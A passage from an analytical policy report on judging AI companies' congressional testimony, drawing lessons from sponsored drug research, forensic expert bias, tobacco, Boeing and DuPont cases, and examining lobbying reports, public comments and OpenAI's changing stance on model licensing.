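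The gap was even wider, at 83%, when Oostrom compared only company-funded trials. This makes sense because a rival's trial can be biased toward the other drug, while a university or government agency usually has no reason to prefer either. A committee that hears two AI companies contradict each other should therefore expect the truth to lie between their claims more often than if one of them were neutral.

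### Bias without false data

Checking studies' methods wouldn't have caught the bias in drug research. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did no worse than others on the standard checks, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

Some of the bias enters through the choice of question, before anybody collects data, so even excellent studies can contribute to it. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes work by Fabbri and colleagues on research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% at highly processed food. The same article cites a 2006 overview of drug trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same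 drug, so they couldn't show that a competitor's drug was better.

Oostrom gives the example of St. John's wort, a herbal remedy. An unsponsored 1996 analysis concluded that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. Critics replied that Pfizer had picked seriously depressed patients, and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not recommend it for them. Both findings could be correct, but a reader who saw only one would be misled.

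Selective publication can also introduce bias after a trial ends. Oostrom found that a sponsored drug's good results were much more likely to be published than its bad ones, and that this gap was smaller when the manufacturer was not involved. Adding plausible numbers of unpublished trials to the sample reduced the effect of sponsorship by half under one assumption and by about 90% under another. These estimates are rough because nobody knows how many trials are missing. Design features that Oostrom could observe, such as dosage and patients' age, accounted for only about 4% of the effect, though that estimate is also imprecise.

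If companies hide trials with unfavorable results, requiring them to announce each trial before it starts should help. Leading medical journals began to require this in 2005, and the effect of sponsorship fell afterwards. The effect was also smaller for trials that researchers had registered in advance, although other norms were changing in the same years and could explain some of the improvement. A 2007 US law also required companies to report results, but Oostrom cites a 2020 investigation which found that fewer than half complied and that the government had never fined anyone.

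Finally, researchers can report their results accurately but overstate them in their conclusions, so officials who read only the summary see the overstated version. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others.

### Experts who don't notice their own bias

None of this requires dishonesty, and one experiment shows how little it takes to bias an expert. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. As Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes it, a lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defense. The experts then scored the same files for $100 apiece. Only four guessed that the case was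 staged.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. On a checklist for psychopathy, the averages differed by about three points on all three main files. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as a trial would. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement should produce that result in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest difference between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time.

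Experience and specialty did not explain the differences. Afterwards the researchers sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias. Public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named veterans. Asking witnesses whether money has affected their judgment therefore seems unlikely to reveal much.

Not all paid experts are biased. Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that some participants showed no bias. Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each that the defense, the prosecution's side or the court had hired them. The three groups' ratings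 of the accusation's credibility did not differ significantly, but those working for the defense emphasized evidence against the accusation more than those working for the prosecution's side did. Half of the participants used a method from intelligence analysis that compares rival explanations in a grid, and it made no significant difference. The study was smaller than planned and could have missed modest effects. A slanted choice of evidence matters a good deal at a hearing, because the evidence may be all that the members remember.

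In those experiments, the researchers assigned experts to a side, but in real life experts choose whom to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Of these, 140 would accept a capital case from any side, 18 would refuse only the prosecution, and none would refuse only the defense. The 18 were more opposed to the death penalty than the 140. So testimony can be slanted because of who takes the job as well as how the job affects them, and the second effect may add to the first.

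### The tobacco executives under oath

Critics of industry testimony usually cite tobacco, with good reason. On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven US tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. According to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, William Campbell, the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, also said that the company did not add nicotine to its cigarettes or control nicotine levels, that smoking was not addictive, and that the company had not suppressed a study on nicotine by one of its own scientists.

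Much of this testimony was detailed. Campbell said that filters cut nicotine by 35% to 45%, that none of the more than 400 quality checks during manufacturing measured nicotine, and that the researcher in question had published two papers and five abstracts on related work. Campbell also invited the members to visit the factory. Such detail makes a witness sound open, but members of Congress who checked every figure would have learned little about what the company knew about addiction.

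According to a report by the U.S. Surgeon General, leaked documents from Brown & Williamson, another of the seven companies, showed that manufacturers had known that tobacco was addictive and caused cancer and had concealed the evidence for decades. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled against the industry in a civil racketeering case. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that she found that over more than 50 years the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted. The nicotine finding contradicts the 1994 testimony. Kessler did not accept everything the government alleged, and found no proof that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

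In 1964, a committee advising the Surgeon General called smoking a mere "habituation" rather than an addiction. Mars and Ling (2008) show that this conclusion depended partly on the World Health Organization's 1957 definition of addiction, which included intoxication. Maurice Seevers, the member who insisted on that definition, had been a paid consultant to the American Tobacco Company. He had resigned only for the length of the committee's work and wanted the job back afterwards. Another member recalled that they had thought smoking was addictive in the ordinary sense. Mars and Ling call the evidence that Seevers was serving the industry suggestive but not conclusive.

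The Surgeon General dropped the old definition of addiction in 1988. Six years later, Campbell still told Congress that smoking couldn't be an addiction because "no one gets drunk from cigarettes." Mars and Ling quote a 1980 memo in which an employee of the industry's trade association passed on a warning from Philip Morris's lawyers that the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. The industry therefore had an interest in keeping the term's meaning narrow, and the sworn statement used that term to express a belief. The subcommittee would have done better to ask what the companies' own experiments on nicotine had found, and to demand the results.

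The correction came late. Philip Morris openly accepted that smoking was addictive in October 1999, and the statements that Kessler ordered the companies to publish did not appear until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Penalties in the meantime were small. When eleven Philip Morris executives broke a court order to preserve documents, the court barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Philip Morris had told Congress that it lost more than a hundred times that amount on a cigarette with almost no nicotine.

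### What Boeing left out

The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel to AI than tobacco is in one respect, because the danger lay in software that the regulator understood less well than the manufacturer did. The software, called MCAS, could push the airplane's nose down without pilot input and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

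Boeing initially told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS would act only in rare high-speed maneuvers, but later extended the system to low speeds. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The two had learned of the change in 2016 and kept it from the group, which then left MCAS out of its report on training. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022, so the company's admission did not settle who was personally to blame.

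Boeing had an unusually clear commercial stake in how pilots were trained for the MAX. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a contract under which Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million per airplane if the MAX required flight simulator training. The committee also found that Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots, in a 2012 simulator test, had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake and had called the result catastrophic.

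Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf were among those who should have passed it on. The FAA delegates certification work in this way because it can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every airplane, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. But these engineers still worked for Boeing, so the FAA was in effect relying on inspectors with a stake in the outcome. Several of them knew about the 2012 test. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

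Boeing's failure was mostly that it did not tell the FAA when it changed MCAS. Its original description may have been accurate for the system as it then stood, but the FAA had no independent way of knowing that it needed an update. An AI company could leave a regulator in the same position by describing its safeguards correctly in January and changing them in March without saying so.

### DuPont, CFCs and a profitable truth

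In the examples so far, experts had a commercial reason to say that a product was safe. DuPont's behavior over CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, shows that a company can also profit from a correct warning.

In 1974 two university chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the science for years, while promising in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Casper and colleagues list ozone, tobacco, acid rain and climate change as debates in which industry delayed regulation by casting doubt on the risk.

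DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986, a year before governments agreed to cut them under the Montreal Protocol. As late as March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On March 15 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

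James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont stood to gain from the CFC phase-out. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, while the substitutes would sell for more, and DuPont was well placed to develop them. An international rule also bound its foreign competitors, which a US ban would not have done. This is a good example of raising rivals' costs, but it doesn't show that DuPont had planned it all along. The company had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, which would be odd if it was preparing to seek a ban, and the panel's report is enough to explain the timing of the last step.

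DuPont's motive hardly mattered for an official in 1988, because the evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone came from scientists who had nothing to sell. An official who looked only at the company's incentives might have wrongly dismissed the ozone problem as a trick to sell expensive refrigerants. Trusting DuPont's doubts ten years earlier would also have been a mistake, since CFCs were already destroying ozone then.

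### Which mechanisms carry over to AI?

Of the problems seen in other fields, interested experts' choice of which questions to study carries over most directly to AI. AI companies decide which dangers to test for, and some are much easier to test for than others. Casper and colleagues give the example of social bias in language models, where open insults are easy to find and train away but subtler associations survive. A company can therefore honestly report a long list of tests that misses the main problem. Outside academics may not fill the gap, because many depend on the same companies. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organizations by papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They also cite Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point worked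 for big technology companies or taken their money.

Selective publication is probably a worse problem in AI than in medicine. Oostrom could measure it only because universities, governments and rival firms could buy the same drugs and run their own trials. Nobody can buy an unreleased model, so if a company runs ten safety tests on one and reports six, no one else has results that would show some are missing.

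Allegiance should bias AI researchers too, though no one has run Murrie's experiment on them. The forensic experts shifted their scores after a short talk with a lawyer and the promise of a few hundred dollars, while an AI researcher may have spent years at a company and own shares in it. Self-selection also matters, since people who think nobody should build frontier models are unlikely to apply for a job building them. Critics self-select too. An advocacy group that warns about AI will attract people who already find it alarming, and they will read an ambiguous test result as evidence of danger.

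Murrie found a smaller shift on the second of the two measures, which Otzipka and Volbert describe as the more standardized. By analogy, a company's report that a model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks should be less vulnerable to allegiance than its judgment that the risk of misuse is "low", provided that the company didn't choose the tasks to suit itself.

One shouldn't assume that AI companies are deceitful just because companies in other fields were. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of three quotations come from the tobacco and fossil fuel debates and which from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but a call for more evidence is sometimes right. The tobacco companies' calls were dishonest because they contradicted the companies' own files. The contents page of Kessler's (2006) opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris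 USA, Inc* says that scientists had reached no consensus on smoking and disease before 1964, but that the companies already recognized the evidence internally while denying it in public. To make the same charge against an AI company, a critic would need to show that its statements about a test or an incident contradicted its records.

Older industries are a poor guide to the direction of bias in AI companies' testimony. Cigarette makers, drug companies and Boeing nearly always gained by saying their products were safe or effective, so readers could tell which way to correct. AI companies can gain by either playing down or emphasizing the dangers of their products, so policymakers can't subtract an average "sponsorship effect" from their testimony.

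DuPont is the nearest precedent for a company that gains from a rule on its own product, but officials didn't have to take DuPont's word, because scientists could measure ozone without its permission. By contrast, when an AI company warns about a model that only its own staff have tested, it supplies the only test evidence for a rule it stands to gain from.

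## What do lobbying reports and written comments reveal?

Before a hearing, committee staff can consult two kinds of public records to learn what an AI company stands to gain from its testimony. Lobbying reports are quarterly filings in which US lobbyists and their employers state what they spent, which issues they raised and which parts of the government they contacted. The company's written comments to agencies contain its arguments.

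### One company's report, line by line

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms and organizations that employ their own lobbyists to file lobbying reports. Anthropic (2026) filed one on April 20, 2026, for the first three months of the year.

The first lines of the report identify the registrant, who did the lobbying, and the client, who wanted it done. Anthropic is both, because the report covers its own staff. Outside firms file their own reports. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid has registered to lobby for Anthropic, and its registration states that a lobbying firm must register each client separately. A reader who wants to see all the lobbying done for Anthropic therefore has to find reports from several filers.

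Anthropic reported $1,560,000 in lobbying expenses. Companies must give a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and can choose among three accounting methods. Anthropic chose Method A, which uses the Act's definition of lobbying, while the other two use definitions from the tax code. Because the definitions differ, two companies could do the same lobbying and report different amounts.

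Anthropic listed what it had lobbied on under three headings: the computer industry, science and technology, and defense. Some entries name a bill, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose entry also includes "matters related to export controls and model distillation". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Other entries give only a topic, such as AI in health care. One, on military procurement, lists "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy". An acceptable use policy is a company's rules for what customers may do with its product, so a committee hearing Anthropic on AI safety could learn from this entry that the company was also lobbying about its terms of business with the military.

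The next line lists the House, the Senate and the White House Office as the bodies contacted. The report then names seven lobbyists and any government posts they used to hold. Three were new. Benjamin Merkel had been a special assistant to the president and Senate liaison until January 2025, after about 12 years with Senator Murray. Justin Maturo had been a deputy chief of staff in the House until January 2026, the month the quarter began. Anthony Cimino, who filed the report, had worked for the Financial Services Committee until 2012. The last lines are for disclosing lobbyists' criminal convictions and foreign entities with an interest in the lobbying. Anthropic listed none.

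It helps to read more than one report. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the same seven people but leaves the column for past posts blank, so someone who read only that report would not learn that any of them had worked in government.

### What the form leaves out

The form has no line for the filer's position on a bill. Anthropic's entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act would look the same whether the company wanted Congress to pass the bill, reject it or change one sentence. A register like the European Parliament's, described earlier, would provide this missing information.

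The form also doesn't require filers to report what anyone said. A lobbyist could tell one senator that a model is dangerous and another that it is safe, then report both conversations in a single line about "legislation, regulations and standards."

It is also hard to match a bill to the officials who heard about it. In the second quarter Anthropic used seven headings instead of three, and two bills, the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act, appear on both the consumer issues page and the computer industry page. The consumer issues page lists no other bills and names only the House and Senate as contacts. The contacts on the computer industry page include the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, so Anthropic may have raised the two bills with the White House even though the consumer issues page doesn't list it.

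Companies differ in how much detail they volunteer in their lobbying reports. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, when the company spent $890,000 on lobbying. It describes the company's work on the computer industry as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" and names no bill under any heading. A reader who compared it with Anthropic's filing might conclude that Anthropic was trying to influence far more legislation, when Anthropic may only have described its lobbying in more detail. If critics use a detailed report against the company that filed it, other companies will include less detail in theirs.

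Some of the most important conversations may not appear in lobbying reports. The Act treats people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client over three months, so a chief executive who meets a few senators a year does not have to be listed. OpenAI's report names four lobbyists but not Sam Altman, though senators would probably remember a meeting with him better.

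The Act also excludes testimony to a congressional committee from its definition of a lobbying contact. This makes some sense, because hearings have a public record and their own disclosure rules for witnesses. But a lobbying report won't show that a company testified, and a hearing record won't show that the company's lobbyists had spent the previous month on the same bill, so staff have to compare the two themselves.

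### What the 2026 totals measure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That was barely more than the $5.8 million reported in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so spending grew much faster at the three AI specialists than at Meta.

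The $7.5 million is hard to reconcile with other counts. POGO, a watchdog group, calls it a 22% increase on the second quarter, which implies the three companies spent about $6.1 million that quarter. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives second-quarter amounts of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a total of $4.42 million. POGO may have added the reports of outside firms to the companies' own. If so, it may have counted some money twice, because a company's own total should already include those firms' fees. Anyone who quotes a lobbying total should say whose reports it includes.

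Lobbying totals also cover every subject a company lobbied on. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found that Meta's first-quarter report listed data privacy, encryption and cross-border data flows along with AI, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its spending concerned AI, or AI safety in particular.

Counts of lobbyists have the same weakness. *Generative Influence*, a February 2026 report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, had reported lobbying on AI issues. The count includes lobbying on artificial intelligence, data centers or autonomous vehicles, so a lobbyist who worked only on a data center's electricity supply counts as much as one who fought a safety bill. Public Citizen says that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." That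 may be true, but the count can't show it because it doesn't separate supporters of a rule from its opponents.

Changes over time are more informative, because they indicate when a company began to care more about what the government might do. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and it lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It has also hired firms aligned with each party, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Staff can reasonably conclude that Anthropic thought it had a lot to gain or lose in Washington, though they could have guessed this without the reports.

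Lobbying spending is weak evidence that a company believes its own safety claims. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion. A company that size could spend $2 million a quarter promoting a claim it thought false and hardly notice the expense.

### Election money

Lobbying reports also omit election spending, which is much larger. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million that AI developers and leading individuals gave to super PACs and dark money groups before the November 2026 midterms. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they act independently of candidates, and dark money groups do not disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among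 the donors. By comparison, POGO's figures imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent roughly $18 million on lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

The election spending total depends on who is counted. After the first quarter, Tech Oversight, a campaign group that draws on figures from the nonprofit Issue One, estimated that technology companies had already paid super PACs more than $190 million.

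Political money from the AI industry supports both sides of the regulation debate, but the side that wants less regulation had more of it. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with money from Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, wants fewer state AI laws and a light national framework. Meta set up its own super PACs that year to oppose state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Leading the Future alone had announced more than $100 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." POGO notes in the same article that some companies favor more oversight.

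Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total therefore combines money from donors who want opposite things. The center argues in its report that AI donors are drowning out the public, and it wants limits on election spending by corporations and billionaires. A single total makes sense for that argument, which applies to money on both sides. But a staff member who wants to know what a witness's company is seeking has to look up which group the company gave to.

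Donations are in one respect easier to interpret than lobbying reports, because the groups they fund campaign in public and say what they want. But donations, like lobbying, don't show whether a safety claim is true. Donors on either side could be acting from conviction, commercial interest or both.

Campaign contributions are also disclosed separately from lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic registered a political action committee, AnthroPAC, with the Federal Election Commission in April. AnthroPAC will give to candidates in both parties, using voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year each. A committee member can therefore use election filings, rather than lobbying reports, to find out whether a witness's colleagues have contributed to the member's own campaign.

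### What commenters cite

Written comments show which side a company takes and why. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must generally invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study by four researchers at the University of Washington, measured how much evidence these comments contain and where it comes from.

The researchers searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish proposed rules and requests for information, for terms such as "large language model" and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets (each a file on a single proposal or request) that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They collected 13,698 comments from these dockets, some through freedom of information requests. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of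 them from individuals, and removed duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. That left 2,664 comments. One of the study's regression tables lists only 26 dockets, so the final comments may come from fewer than 40.

A language model then extracted the citations. On comments the researchers had labeled by hand, it found 90% of the sentences that contained citations, and 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers sorted 26,540 cited sources into websites, research articles, government documents and legal sources, and sorted the commenters into six types. They then estimated how many sources each type of commenter would cite in comments of the same length, adjusting for organizations that comment often and dockets that invite more citations.

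The numbers in the table are calculated from the study's regression tables. Each compares a group's citations with those of businesses, so 2 means twice as many citations as businesses in a comment of equal length.

| Commenter | All sources | Websites | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
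| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.68 | 1.15 | 2.13 | 3.05 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.61 | 5.56 | 3.33 | 2.78 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 2.52 | 3.47 | 2.04 | 2.24 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.42 | 7.84 | 1.44 | 1.06 |

In a comment of typical length, a business cites about four sources, a civil society group about nine, and a university nearly ten. The overall gap between businesses and each of the other groups is too large to be chance, although the estimate for government bodies is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.29 to 3.59. Some of the gaps for particular kinds of source could be chance. For example, research articles are the only kind that universities clearly cite more than businesses do.

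Businesses cited mostly websites. For every 100 websites, they cited an estimated 17 research articles, 32 government documents and 6 legal sources. The websites could be anything from technical reports to company blogs, and the researchers did not study their content. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited twice as many government documents and three times as many legal sources. The researchers suggest that companies may be speaking from experience and leaving legal arguments to their associations. If they are right, a staff member who reads only a company's own comment will miss part of its case.

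About half of business comments contained at least one self-citation, but no type of commenter differed reliably from any other. The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more often than others do, because an earlier study of food companies had found this. Just 38 of 779 commenters, or 5%, accounted for 55% of self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The method detects self-citations to research articles better than those to websites, and businesses mostly cite websites, so it may have missed some of theirs.

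Businesses did not stand out in their use of preprints either. Preprints, which are papers released before peer review, made up 42% of all citations to research. The raw share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, but the differences between types of organization disappeared once the researchers accounted for the habits of individual organizations. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

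The researchers found a difference only when they looked at self-citation and preprints together. Businesses cited their own research 117 times, and 75 of those citations (64%) were to preprints, compared with 49% for civil society groups and 39% for universities. The researchers present this as a lead for further work. In their discussion, they go further and say that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but their table contradicts this. Universities' own papers made up 40% of the research they cited, while businesses' own papers made up only 16%. A fairer conclusion is that when a business cites its own research, a staff member should check whether anyone outside the company has reviewed it.

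### Do companies overwhelm regulators with information?

The study partly tested information capture, an idea the law professor Wendy Wagner put forward in 2010. As *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarizes it, regulated companies can gain control over an agency's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. The agency has to consider all of it, and groups with less money can't keep up.

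The researchers found little support for information capture through public comments alone. Companies cite less technical literature in their comments than other commenters do, but we would expect them to cite more if they were overwhelming agencies with it.

This is weaker evidence against Wagner than it first appears. The comparison holds length constant, so the citation ratios won't show whether companies overwhelm an agency with longer comments, or with more of them. Businesses submitted 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. A company can also overwhelm an agency with unsourced engineering detail that nobody can look up. In the terms used earlier, sourced claims are closer to verifiable disclosure and unsourced ones to cheap talk.

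The study also provides little evidence about frontier AI companies in particular. Its "business" category includes any company that commented on an AI docket, and the 40 dockets came from 10 agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could cite far more or far less than the average business without changing the result much.

Companies' thin citations also have an innocent explanation. Much of what only a frontier developer knows is unpublished, so the developer has nothing to cite for it, while a university that studies AI from outside has to rely on publications. The researchers criticize businesses for asking for "evidence-based policymaking" while citing little evidence, which is fair where published evidence exists. Otherwise, an agency should ask to see the company's test results rather than count its citations.

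The study's title comes from a distinction between "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choices before policymakers, and "honest brokers", who use it to widen them. The researchers count civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many sources of every kind. But the study did not record which policies a comment supported or how it used its sources, and people who cite a lot of research may still cite only papers that support their position. The researchers mention work by Furnas and colleagues on congressional committees and think tanks, which found that only 5% of cited papers were cited by both parties' sides.

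Hemmerich and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by sorting comments on the Food and Drug Administration's proposed tobacco rules by position. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* reports that they found opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. This comparison is more useful to a regulator because it connects the quality of the evidence with the conclusion it supports. The same pattern may not hold in AI, where companies don't all want weaker rules. Every type of commenter on AI also cites preprints, so a lack of peer review is weaker evidence of motive.

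Interviews give a different picture of industry influence from either set of comments. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts on US AI policy how the industry tries to shape it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten influence over academic research. Nine mentioned the management of information, which is closest to Wagner's idea. Seven mentioned the industry's prestige, and seven its influence on the media.

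These numbers measure how many experts thought of each method, not how well it works. Still, if the experts are right about agenda-setting, the industry's influence would be hard to see in the comments the study examined, because companies comment on a question that an agency has already chosen. A conversation that no lobbying report describes may already have led the agency to ask about export controls and not about unreleased models.

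Comments may not change many rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* reviews earlier studies, which conflict. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love (2026) studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do so partly to defend their rules in court. Frequent citations of a company's comment in a final rule therefore don't show that the company got what it wanted.

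### What staff can infer before a hearing

Suppose Anthropic is about to testify in favor of tighter export controls on AI chips. Staff could learn from its lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026 that it had lobbied on the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act and had been in touch with the Commerce Department. They would then know that the witness was not a disinterested expert. They could ask whether Anthropic had supported either bill and what it had asked the Commerce Department to do, since the report would not include those details.

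A company may have lobbied on a bill that its report doesn't name. If OpenAI testified on the same subject and its latest report said only "artificial intelligence", staff could not infer that it had not lobbied on the two bills. They should ask both companies the same question. Otherwise, they will question Anthropic more closely because it disclosed more.

Comments are better for checking consistency. If a company told an agency in writing that a testing rule was unworkable and then tells a committee that it welcomes testing, staff can read out the earlier statement and ask what changed. The company may have a good answer, because the rule or the technology may be different. Staff can also check the sources the company cites, starting with its own work, and ask for the data behind any important claim that has no source. They should do the same with comments from universities and advocacy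 groups, since the organizations that cite their own work most include many of both.

Lobbying reports and written comments can't settle whether a safety claim is true. A company that would gain from export controls would probably lobby for them whether or not foreign AI was dangerous, so its lobbying should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. The same goes for a company that lobbies against a testing rule it would find expensive.

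## Did companies' testimony change when their interests changed?

A lobbying report covers only three months, but hearing records and company letters go back to 2023, long enough to show what makes a company change its position. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their positions on whether a government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model, a central question of AI policy.

New evidence about AI could explain why companies changed their testimony, but so could a larger commercial stake or a different political mood in Washington. These often shifted together, so the exact timing and wording of each change in testimony matter.

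### OpenAI asks for licenses, then calls approval "disastrous"

Sam Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he suggested that the government consider licensing and testing models above a certain capability level. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three specific rules, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape.

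Altman wanted lighter rules for startups, researchers and open-source developers. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licenses were for systems closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that works at a human level in many fields, and not for what models could do at the time. The proposal would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) made an even milder request for "licensing or registration", since registering a model is much easier than getting permission to release it.

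Two years later Altman opposed prior approval. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025 (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025), the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "heavy handed" approval process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed, as did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who warned that preapproval requirements, including those of individual states, would slow innovation.

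Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked if self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but said he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He had still reversed his position on the substance, because a license that depends on passing tests before release is a form of prior approval. He was also the only one of the four witnesses who didn't think NIST, the country's standards agency, needed to set AI standards, though he said it could help.

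Altman's main evidence for his new position was that OpenAI's new products reached Europe late because of the process required there before release. Such delays hurt users and OpenAI, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous the models are. In his written statement in 2025, Altman predicted AGI before the end of President Trump's term. By his own reasoning in 2023, that should have strengthened the case for licenses.

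### What OpenAI supported in 2026

In early June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on existing state laws, with a bigger role for the government's AI testing center. The same week, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Altman would also ask Congress for more money for testing. No senator had asked him a leading question this time, so his answer in 2025 was probably not just politeness to Cruz.

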